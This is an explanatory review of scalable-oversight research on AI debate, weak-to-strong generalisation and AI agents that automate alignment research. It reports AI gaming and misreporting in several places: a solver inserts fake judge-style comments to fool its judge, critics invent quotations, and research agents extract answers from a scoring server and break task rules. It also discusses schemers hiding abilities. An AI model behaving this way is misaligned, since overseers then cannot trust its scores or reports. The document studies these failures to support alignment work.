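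Failed experiments with this design aren't decisive either, because the debaters may just be too weak. A 2023 study using the same set of stories found that debate helped when the debaters were people but not when they were copies of GPT-4. Just months later, Khan and colleagues got good results from AI debaters, but even then judges most often reached a wrong verdict because the honest debater had argued badly.

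### When the judge can see the whole task

Earlier studies suggest that debate helps less when the judge can already see the relevant facts, as we would expect if it helps mainly by passing on hidden ones. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when it still helps. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic from the same model agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model that could see the whole problem then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the same judge heard only the proposer's defence.

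The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models tested and made no clear difference in the other two. The score averaged the judge's accuracy on right solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones, so a judge couldn't raise it by always giving the same verdict. In the three pairs where the critic helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones hardly any more often.

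The successful pairs differed from the others in that the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the judge checked the solution much less often when it had a critic's opinion, and summarised that opinion instead. A judge that defers in this way can be no better than the critic. Elasky and colleagues point out that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and that the successful pairs were made up of more capable models to begin with.

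Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later replies added nothing measurable. In these tasks, a single independent critique was therefore about as good as a full debate and required less work.

### Judges with opinions, and debaters with tricks

People often already have a view on the claim they are judging. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested whether AI debate helps in such cases, using factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while a single AI adviser lowered it slightly. With debate, AI judges that imitated people of particular backgrounds reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

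Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that debate still helped people in other subjects, but the advantage of model judges did not hold up. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known technologies and had about half of the judges begin with a mistaken general belief. They did not hide a text from the judges. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but a single adviser did not. Debate did correct mistaken beliefs, but people's final accuracy was only 7.6 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing.

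Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. That rise isn't statistically significant, so it is weak evidence.

Results for weaker models were mixed. In one set-up, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be chance. Panels of models didn't do significantly better. *SLMJury* (2026) similarly reports that the best jury of three beat the best single model by only 0.06 points, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. When members of a panel of identical models discussed a case, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong one. People did best with weighted voting, reaching 65.3%.

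Judges may also respond to how a debater argues. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had models debate which of two suspects was guilty in detective stories with known culprits. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, rely on logical fallacies, or anchor on a point made early. The 369 human judges shifted by 8.6 percentage points (plausible range about 3 to 14) towards the side that used the trick, whether or not that side was right. The study had too few judges to show that any one trick worked by itself.

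Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But training a model to win debates would select for persuasive rhetoric in a similar way. If both sides learned the same tricks, the effects might partly cancel out, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Training a model against the judge

Most of these experiments only collect judges' verdicts. In training, a model is repeatedly rewarded based on a judge's verdicts, which gives it many chances to discover what fools the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model to solve hard mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. The researchers had the correct answers but didn't use them in this training.

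When the judge worked alone, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. The solver had learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's own, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Meanwhile, the judge's reasoning became shorter and more superficial.

Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to also act as a critic, with a reward for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge's accuracy stayed about the same throughout training. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two results. The solver's accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the two-point gain because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

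Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. They fixed the problem with limits of up to 150 words, but these also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

They also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and allowing it fewer than 50 words. The critic then routinely made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply brought its accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the stronger judge and one critique. So replies can help during training, even though they added nothing in Elasky's tests, where no model was learning to exploit the judge.

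Kenton and colleagues report that another group, working at about the same time on easier problems, also made solvers more accurate but found that critics exploited the judge more as training went on. In mathematics, debate can delay reward hacking a good deal, but it is too early to say that debate prevents it.

### As the gap between judge and judged grows

For their study of chained oversight, Engels and colleagues gave each model two Elo scores, one for its skill as an overseer and one for its skill as an opponent trying to defeat oversight. If the overseer's score is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the overseer wins with probability

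1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The key quantity is how fast these scores rise as models become more capable in general. Suppose an overseer starts 200 points ahead of an equally capable opponent and so wins 76% of the time. The opponent then gains 400 points of general ability. If its score in the game also rises by 400, it moves 200 points ahead and the overseer wins only 24% of the time. If its score rises by only 100, the overseer stays 100 points ahead and wins 64% of the time.

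Debate looked favourable by this measure. On questions designed to catch common falsehoods, more capable models were better judges but, as debaters, didn't win more often against the judge. The second result partly follows from the setup, because improving both debaters also improves the one arguing for the true answer. On another set of questions, greater ability made little difference to either score.

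The results for code were less favourable. Models with greater general ability were much better at hiding malicious features in programs, but only slightly better at detecting them. However, the improvement in hiding came mostly from writing features that worked, and these weren't harder to spot than those written by weaker models.

The overseers were all AI models. People won't become more capable as the models do, so an unaided human judge would face stronger opponents without improving. This is a good reason to give human judges AI assistants, provided people can tell when the assistants are right.

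### Little progress on hard fuzzy tasks

Most of these tasks have definite answers, unlike the hard fuzzy tasks on which Leike's team made little progress in 2025. He wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the team didn't know why. The team's best guess was that reasoning doesn't help with the fuzzy tasks it had labels for, so methods that supply more reasoning don't help either.

For example, suppose the task is to predict which of two jokes most people will find funnier. Neither a longer analysis nor a debate may help a judge find the answer. This would fit what Elasky and colleagues found, because a critic that gains nothing from thinking about a task has no advantage to pass on to the judge. If the guess is right, the failure is better evidence about the labelled tasks than about alignment research, where reasoning surely helps.

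Wrong labels could have the same effect. If the people who labelled a task made systematic mistakes, assistance that improved a judge's reasoning could lead the judge to disagree with the label, which would make the assistance look useless or harmful. Researchers would need another way to establish the correct answer to tell these explanations apart, and the lack of one is largely what makes fuzzy tasks hard.

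Later results haven't overturned Leike's statement. Many judges lacked the knowledge needed to assess the statements Carro and colleagues wrote about little-known technologies, but each of those statements was either true or false. Elasky and colleagues call it a hypothesis that their findings apply to fuzzier work. Kenton and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the most critical open question was whether the benefits of debate carry over to areas where nobody can verify the answer. They expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to spot there.

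### From a quiz answer to a research paper

A judge can settle a question about a story with the right quotation. A programmer can check a complaint about a code patch by running the patch on the input that supposedly breaks it. A research paper contains many claims of both kinds, and AI critics should help with those. They could point out a number in the text that disagrees with a table, or an analysis script that silently drops part of the data. The reviewer would still need access to the data and code, and time to check the complaint.

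Complaints that something is missing are harder to check. Most of the model's critiques in the experiment by Saunders and colleagues were about omissions, but reviewers could confirm them by looking at the original text. If a critic objects that a research paper lacks a control experiment, the reviewer instead has to judge whether the experiment would have changed the conclusion, and may have to run it to find out. A critic who sees only the finished paper also can't check the small judgement calls the researcher made along the way, or cite a plot the researcher never made.

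Bowkis and colleagues' doubts about debating a safety assessment also apply to debating a paper's overall conclusion. Both debaters may lack a quotation or test that settles whether a result from a small model applies to a large one. The debaters' style could then sway judges more than it did in the detective stories, where the judges at least had a fixed set of facts.

Researchers could test AI help on whole papers by planting errors in them, as Leike proposed for other work. They could see whether an AI critic finds more errors than the reviewers do, and whether the reviewers check its complaints. Someone in Leike's audience warned that judges might detect signs of tampering instead of the error. Leike agreed that this could be a problem, particularly if one AI system plants the error and a similar one helps look for it. Researchers can plant only the kinds of error they know about, so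 they could measure how well a critic helps reviewers find a faulty statistical test, but not a false assumption that everyone in the field shares.

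## Experiments in which weak supervisors train stronger models

A reviewer will miss some mistakes even with an AI critic's help, and a model trained on the reviewer's verdicts will learn from the wrong ones too. Researchers who study weak-to-strong generalisation measure how far such a model can still surpass its supervisor.

### A small model in place of a person

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, including Leike and Sutskever, designed the experiment that most later work copies. It has three steps.

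1. Train a small model on correct answers to some task, then have it label new examples. Its labels contain its mistakes.
2. Train a large model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model could do with perfect supervision.

The small model stands in for people and the large one for a system smarter than people. Nobody can run the experiment on the real case, because no system is yet generally smarter than people and nobody would have the correct answers that the third step needs. With two existing models, researchers have the correct answers and can measure how much the bad labels reduce the large model's performance.

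The large model, or student, might be expected to do better than its supervisor because of what it already knows. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably has some grasp of whether code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only has to indicate which of the things the student knows is wanted, rather than teach it anything new. But the training rewards the student for reproducing the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, so a student that did this perfectly would be no better than its supervisor.

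### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered (PGR) as

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score).

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 81%. The student has gained 21 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 21/30, or 0.7. A student that performs as well as its supervisor gets 0, one that matches the ceiling gets 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative number.

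The measure is unreliable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 62%, a student at 61.4% also has a PGR of 0.7. But on a test of 1,000 questions, a score can easily be off by 1.5 points in either direction by chance, which would put the PGR anywhere from just below 0 to about 1.4. The same error in the first example would change the PGR by only 0.05. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that repeated the experiment on open models, left out four of its 25 datasets because the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model were all nearly perfect on them.

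A badly estimated ceiling also distorts the result. If researchers train the ceiling model carelessly and it reaches 85% instead of 90%, the same student's PGR rises from 0.7 to 0.84. An extra training step that improves any model, whatever labels it learns from, can also inflate PGR if only the student gets it. When Burns and colleagues added such a step, they gave it to the ceiling model too.

Even a correct PGR isn't enough to tell which mistakes the student still makes. If the ceiling is 90% accuracy, a student with a PGR of 0.97 is still wrong about 11% of the time, and those errors could be in the cases people care about most.

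### What the 2023 experiments found

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on weak labels | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, turned into yes-or-no questions about ethics, common sense, sentiment and so on | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence term, explained below |
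| Chess puzzles, where the model picks the best next move | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, and sometimes above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two ChatGPT answers a person preferred | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

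The stronger models nearly always outperformed their weak supervisors, which was not certain in advance. They did worst at reward modelling, the task closest to how developers align models, and Burns and colleagues couldn't explain why it went so much worse than the language tasks. They concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably work poorly on superhuman models without new methods.

The confidence term encourages the student to trust its own answer when it disagrees with the supervisor. In plain training, the target for each example is the supervisor's label. With the confidence term, the target becomes

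(1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own current answer,

with the student's answer rounded to a definite yes (1) or no (0). Suppose the supervisor puts the chance of "yes" at 70% and the student leans towards "no". Plain training pulls the student towards 70%. With α at 0.75, the highest value in these experiments, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0, or 17.5%, so training makes the student surer of its "no". Burns and colleagues raised α gradually over the first fifth of training, which gave the student time to pick up the task from the labels first.

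With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this term raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did little or reduced performance when the two models were close in size. It also relied on half of the answers in each dataset being "yes", so it would need changes for other kinds of task. It can only help if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor, because it strengthens the student's wrong answers as readily as its right ones.

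In a small test of bootstrapping on chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues had the smallest model train a slightly bigger one, which labelled puzzles for the next, and so on through two intermediate sizes to the largest. This worked much better than having the smallest model label puzzles for the largest directly. The same procedure helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Without bootstrapping, very weak supervisors left some large students worse at chess puzzles than they were before training on them.

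When the gap between the models was large, students often improved at first and then got worse during their first pass through the training data, because they began learning the supervisor's errors. Stopping each language-task student at its best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 points, but finding that moment required the correct answers. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, though they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end.

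### Where the stand-in differs from the real case

Burns and colleagues acknowledged that a small model is an imperfect substitute for a person. Their main worry was that a future model trained on huge amounts of human writing may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including the person's mistakes. In their experiments, by contrast, the large models were rather bad at copying the small models' mistakes, and the largest copied them least.

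To test how much it matters whether the student can easily copy the supervisor's errors, the researchers added a sentence to each question stating the supervisor's opinion. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to practically zero, or from about 0.8 to about 0.05 with the confidence term. When they made the supervisor's errors random, students could average them out and were much more accurate than the labels they were trained on. People's systematic errors are presumably somewhere between these extremes. If so, two supervisors with the same accuracy could produce very different students, depending on how easy their mistakes are to learn.

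The main results may also be too optimistic because the large models' training text included examples of people doing similar tasks. A superhuman model's most useful knowledge might not appear in any human text, and could be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues tested this with image models. The strong models were first trained on pictures without labels, and their supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that scored 56.6%. The better student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 0.42. So the effect doesn't depend entirely on human examples of the task in the strong model's original training data, at least for recognising objects in photographs.

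Two further differences have had little testing. Burns and colleagues measured how accurate their reward models were, but didn't train another model to score well on them. This matters because Kenton and colleagues' mathematics solver learned to fool a judge that had been adequate at the start. The students also had no reason to hide what they knew. Burns and colleagues say their plan assumes that pretrained models won't be schemers. A schemer could give the supervisor's answer whenever that suited it. From its PGR, researchers would learn only that training had failed to bring out its abilities, or would see nothing wrong until the stakes were higher.

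### Follow-up studies

EleutherAI used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with eight billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 of the datasets that had room for improvement, so the basic effect holds outside OpenAI's models. EleutherAI also tried to strengthen the effect by retraining the student on its own corrected labels, dropping suspicious labels, and changing the training objective in several ways, but these attempts mostly failed. The confidence term helped on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement wasn't statistically significant. The 2023 result came from much larger students, so the two findings are compatible, and EleutherAI points out that Burns and colleagues had also found little benefit at this scale.

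Theorists have tried to work out when a student should beat its supervisor. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a family of results that resemble Pythagoras' theorem. In the simplest version, where errors are squared differences and the student could in principle represent the right answer,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor.

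If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the trained student still differs from the supervisor's labels by 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. If the student is flexible enough to match the labels perfectly, no disagreement remains and the theorem guarantees no gain. This matches what happened when Burns and colleagues made the labels easy to copy. The theorem also depends on technical conditions that large networks don't strictly meet.

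Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed how the effect develops as small image networks train. With plenty of data, the student corrects its supervisor's labels early on, but further training can undo the gain. Burns and colleagues saw the same pattern in much larger models, so it probably isn't specific to one experiment.

Other researchers try to avoid relying on the bad labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict which questions the strong model can already answer, and uses the model's own answers for those. The classifier worked to some degree on subjects and difficulty levels outside its training data. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) argues that noisy training samples make strong students unreliable, so it tries to extract better ones from the weak model. It reports consistent gains. EleutherAI stressed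 the need for a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision to confirm that a particular student has learned the right thing, and neither method removes that need.

### AI agents as the researchers

By 2026, weak-to-strong training had also become a test for automated alignment researchers. The problem is worth solving, and PGR measures progress on it with a single number. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study done largely at Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6.

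Each agent had its own isolated workspace, where it could devise methods, write code and train models. The agents shared findings on a forum and stored code where the others could use it. They had no correct labels. To test a method, an agent could send its predictions to a server any number of times, and the server returned the PGR each time. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, small enough for a training run to take under two hours. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

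Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours. This cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including the computing power for training.

The agents clearly did well, but comparing 0.97 with 0.23 makes their advantage look larger than it was. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also started with the humans' code and had far more time. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. Most importantly, the agents could see their test scores throughout, so 0.97 is the best of many attempts on the same test. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this.

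Most of the methods were understandable. One, with a PGR of 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples the supervisor was most confident about, then on all of them at a slower pace. The human researchers had tuned a similar method that favoured confident labels, so details and the number of attempts may account for much of the difference in results. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how often the supervisor was wrong on each kind of example, combined this with the large model's own predictions, and trained the student on the corrected labels. A third, with a PGR of 0.75, kept only the examples whose labels fitted the way the large model grouped similar texts.

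People still helped choose the research directions by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that inspect a model's internals or changing the weight of different training examples. Agents without these starting points soon converged on a few ideas. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that these agents still reached almost three times the human score. Agents given more detailed guidance, in the form of a fixed sequence of steps, did worse than agents that could first run a small experiment and drop an idea that failed.

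#### Transfer to other tasks and a larger model

The researchers then applied two of the agents' methods to tasks not used in the search. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on judging whether mathematical answers were correct and 0.47 on judging code, about twice the human result. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but left the student worse than its supervisor on code, because it relied on the large model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate on code.

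These results are better evidence than the 0.97 score, because the agents hadn't spent days improving their scores on these tasks. They show that at least one method worked on more than one dataset, but also that a high score on one task doesn't guarantee a gain on another.

Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the score by half a point, which could be chance. Anthropic describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say they used the one that had scored 0.78 on the small models. The result therefore doesn't show whether the method that scored 0.97 would work at that scale. Wen and colleagues think the one way they tried of asking the larger model to compare answers may have been too crude, since its preferences were too faint to correct any labels.

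#### Attempts to cheat

The researchers worked hard to make the tasks difficult to game, but the agents still gamed them in ways that none of the researchers had predicted.

- On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and told the student to pick it, ignoring the supervisor.
- On code, agents wrote tests and ran the programs to find out which ones worked. They also worked out which solutions came from the same AI model, and used the fact that some models were right more often.
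- Agents trained with many random seeds, which are arbitrary starting numbers that affect the outcome of training, then kept the luckiest result and built on it.
- Agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server. An agent could submit its predictions twice with a single answer changed, and see which version scored higher. They did this for the five questions they were least sure of.

Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified such entries. Running the code is plainly against the rules, but relying on luck is harder to judge, because any researcher who tries many versions and reports the best one does it to some extent.

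Limiting submissions didn't help much unless the limit was extreme, around ten in hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. Testing on harder or slightly different questions, the usual precaution, didn't help much either, because the shortcuts in mathematics and code worked on those too. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets, as they did. Anthropic adds that people should inspect the methods as well as the scores.

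The study offers some support for Leike's claim that research is easier to judge than to produce. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to come up with the methods themselves. But they already knew from the scores which methods seemed to work. They expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce methods that people can't follow, and suggest training agents to keep their work understandable.

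### A training method and a test of researchers

Weak-to-strong methods matter to Leike's plan because they might be used to train an automated researcher on work that people are bad at judging. They are also a measurable research problem on which developers can test the automated researchers they already have. Anthropic hopes these agents will find a method that works across many subjects, which developers could then use to train the agents themselves on fuzzier tasks, such as deciding the scope of a research project. People would supply flawed judgements, and the agents would learn to scope projects better than those people can.

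But well-scoped research projects have no answer key, so developers couldn't compute a PGR to check whether this had worked. One of the agents' own methods helped on two subjects but did harm on a third, which is a reason not to assume that it would work. Developers could test on more subjects, including ones where the answer is known but requires judgement. That would make the assumption more reasonable, but they still couldn't measure whether it held for the research projects.

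The nine agents' success also has limited implications. They worked on a problem with one objective score, which Anthropic says it chose because it was unusually well suited to automation. The company denies that the result makes its models general-purpose alignment scientists, but suggests that on problems of this kind, people will increasingly lack trustworthy tests rather than ideas. Chen and colleagues later extended this approach to ten alignment failures that public benchmarks already measure.

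### Combining weak labels with AI-assisted judging

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the supervisor labels examples without help. In practice, a developer would first use critique or debate to make the labels as good as possible, then use weak-to-strong training to get beyond the errors that remain. Leike described several such combinations in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. For example, people could compare pairs of answers with an AI critic's help, and the developer could train its strongest model on these comparisons as a reward model. People could also judge a limited number of debates, and a strong model could learn from their verdicts how to judge the rest.

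*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) combined scalable oversight with weak-to-strong training in a small experiment. Two models argued over whether the answer to a science question was correct, a weak model read their final arguments and labelled the answer, and a stronger student trained on the labels. *CritICL* (2026) combines the two approaches without training the larger model. It collects a small model's typical mistakes with critiques of them, and shows a larger model the critiques relevant to each question. Generic critiques helped less, so the small model's mistakes seem to carry useful information. Work on such combinations is still at an early stage, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey, lists efficient ways of combining the two approaches as future research.

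Ansh Radhakrishnan, in a forum post written with help from colleagues, argued that researchers should treat the two approaches as one field and compare them on the same tests. He wrote that researchers had mostly studied them separately because a weak model has to be fairly capable to follow a debate, whereas weak-to-strong training is most interesting when the supervisor is far behind the student. At the time, models were barely good enough to take part in debates, so a supervisor that could follow one couldn't also be far weaker than the student. That obstacle should shrink as the cheapest models improve.

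Leike himself is wary of relying on weak-to-strong training where nobody can check the result. He calls this a "leap of faith", and notes that a superhuman model would probably understand when people were taking it, so that would be a natural time for the model to turn on them. He suggests using the method as a check instead. A developer could train a model on AI-assisted human judgements, then grade its behaviour with a separate reward model, trained with weak-to-strong methods on unassisted human labels. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, and the disagreement shows people where to investigate. Leike would add many other consistency checks, such as asking a model the same question in different ways, so that a dishonest model could pass them all only if it were extremely good at lying.

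The two models could still agree on a wrong answer if the same mistaken belief shaped both sets of human judgements. One reader of Radhakrishnan's post thought assisted judging was the better defence against models that deliberately subvert oversight, because researchers can test it against models told to do so. The reader thought weak-to-strong training could never pass such a test.

Leike estimated how large a gap the combination would have to cover. His educated guess, with sizeable error bars, was that the first automated researcher might correspond to up to 10,000 times the training computation of a human-level model. Plain weak-to-strong training might cover a factor of ten, and the fact that judging work is easier than doing it might cover another factor of ten to a hundred. AI assistance or other techniques would have to cover the remaining factor of ten to a hundred. He also warned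 that a model better than people at every part of alignment research would probably be far better at some parts, which would make the gap larger.

Radhakrishnan doubts that developers need to start by going from easy tasks to hard ones. They could instead train a model on a subject that is as hard as alignment research but that experts can judge well, and hope the skill carries over to alignment. He suggests designing secure cryptography, which also requires thinking about an adversary. The chess experiments by Burns and colleagues give this approach some support. Models trained only on easy puzzles, with correct answers, improved on average but did no better on the hardest puzzles than models with no puzzle training, and sometimes did slightly worse. The experiments don't test whether skill at cryptography would carry over to alignment.

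## Experiments in which AI agents repair measured alignment failures

In the weak-to-strong experiments, the agents tried to raise a single score on a single problem. Developers fixing a real model face many problems, each with several measures, and fixing one problem can make something else worse. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported an experiment in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten common alignment failures, one at a time, by training small open models with two to seven billion parameters.

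### How the agents worked

At the start of each run, four AI agents searched the web for relevant methods and wrote up each one in enough detail for someone to reproduce it. Five automated researchers then worked on the same failure in parallel, following the same steps for every attempt. Their briefing defined the failure, named the benchmarks, and gave the model's current score on each, but it contained no test questions.

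1. The agent read the survey and the results so far, searched the web again, and chose a method.
2. It wrote a short paper on how the method worked, why it should work, and what data it used. The system froze this paper before any result existed, so the agent couldn't change its explanation to suit the outcome.
3. Two AI monitors read the code. One rejected methods that used test data, or text written by the agent itself or by a larger model. The other rejected code that didn't match the paper.
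4. The method trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI training.
5. A separate evaluator tested the trained model and returned the scores. The agent posted them on a forum with its code, where the other four could build on them.

A run lasted up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped rising. Most runs produced between 150 and 220 methods.

Without the ban on text from larger models, an agent could have trained the small model to copy Claude's answers, and a good score would only have shown that Claude behaves well. Agents also submitted a trained model rather than a list of answers, which kept them from extracting correct answers from the evaluator, as some agents had done in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study.

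Each failure also had a held-out benchmark. The agents knew it existed but not which benchmark it was, and the operating system blocked them from reading its data.

### Why the score is a geometric mean

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that training closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that goes from 40% to 70% closes half the gap to 100%, and one that gets worse closes a negative share of it. The formula resembles the PGR, but its upper limit is a perfect score, which the model may be unable to reach.

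The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. If a method closes 0.6 of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third, its ordinary average is 0.4, the same as for a method that closes 0.4 on all three, but its geometric mean is 0. Chen and colleagues chose the geometric mean because a method that helps on two tests and does nothing on another has probably picked up something peculiar to those two. The benchmarks for each failure come from different sources and test for it in different ways, so a method that improves all of them is more likely to have changed the model's behaviour.

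The hardest benchmark therefore largely determines the score. The agents' best method for reducing flattery closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, but its overall score was only 26%, which implies that it closed less than a tenth of the gap on the third. Because the score is a geometric mean, a method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero, the same as a method that does nothing, even if it does well on the other two.

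### Results on the ten failures

The agents improved the score on every failure, though by very different amounts.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed | Size of the larger model tested, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 2 times |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 4.5 times |
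| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in the data it is processing | 79% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request wrapped in a trick | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 4.7 times |
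| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 2 times |
| Flattery | Gives in to the user's stated belief | 26% | 2 times |

For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. For the remaining tests, Chen and colleagues picked whichever of the leading few methods had the best held-out score. The gain on the held-out benchmark persisted when they applied this method to a larger model, often from a different company.

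These are good results, but the held-out benchmarks were narrower than their name suggests. They used new scenarios, subjects or formats, but always tested the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents had worked on. For deception, that meant lying under pressure. Chen and colleagues left out cases where a model lies because someone told it to, which they treat as a separate problem. The tests therefore show that the fix works in new situations of the same kind, but not whether the model has become more honest in general.

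A side experiment shows that a method can do well on a single held-out test and still fail to generalize. One team of agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark to improve. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and 69% on the held-out one, but on two other prompt-injection benchmarks it closed 2% of the gap and widened it by 12%. Three more teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark. Their winning methods improved results on that benchmark but made almost no difference, on average, on tests the teams hadn't seen. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents should be given as many benchmarks as possible to improve. That seems right, and it also means that somebody has to keep supplying good benchmarks.

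### Audits by another AI system

Petri, an automated audit, is the cleaner test because nobody used its results to select methods. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, invents a new situation meant to provoke the failure, talks to the tested model for one, three or five turns, and then grades the worst thing that happened in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The repaired models did better than the originals on almost every failure and conversation length, and so did the larger models.

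The improvement in three-turn audits varied by failure. The winning method for prompt injection lowered the model's score from 8.7 to 2.1, while the winning method for deception lowered it only from 7.5 to 5.7. If 1 is a perfect score, the deception method achieved about 28% of the possible improvement, though it had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. A lower figure is expected because the auditor was trying hard to make the model lie, but a developer who saw only the 82% would greatly overestimate how much the method reduced deception in conversation.

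Chen and colleagues also audited lower-ranked methods for these two failures. A deception method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, about the same as the winner. For prompt injection, the mid-ranked method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. So moving from the middle of the benchmark ranking to the top brought little or no further gain on the audit. Chen and colleagues say they can't tell whether improving on the benchmarks stops helping beyond that point, such small models are already near their limit, or gains continue too slowly to detect with only four methods per failure.

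The researchers reran the search with an extra rule that only methods an AI judge considered surprising could go ahead. On flattery, the best method from this search closed 34% of the gap on the benchmarks, against 23% for the ordinary search after a similar number of attempts. On the audit, it did worse than the ordinary method and only slightly better than no training. On power seeking, the same rule led to a method with the same benchmark score as before but a much better audit result. The benchmark scores did not predict either audit result.

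### What the fixes cost

A developer can make a model safer by making it useless, so the evaluator also tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. It rejected a method if any of these scores fell significantly. Knowledge and mathematics scores mostly held up, but the fix for reward hacking lowered the mathematics score by ten points and the fix for social bias lowered it by five.

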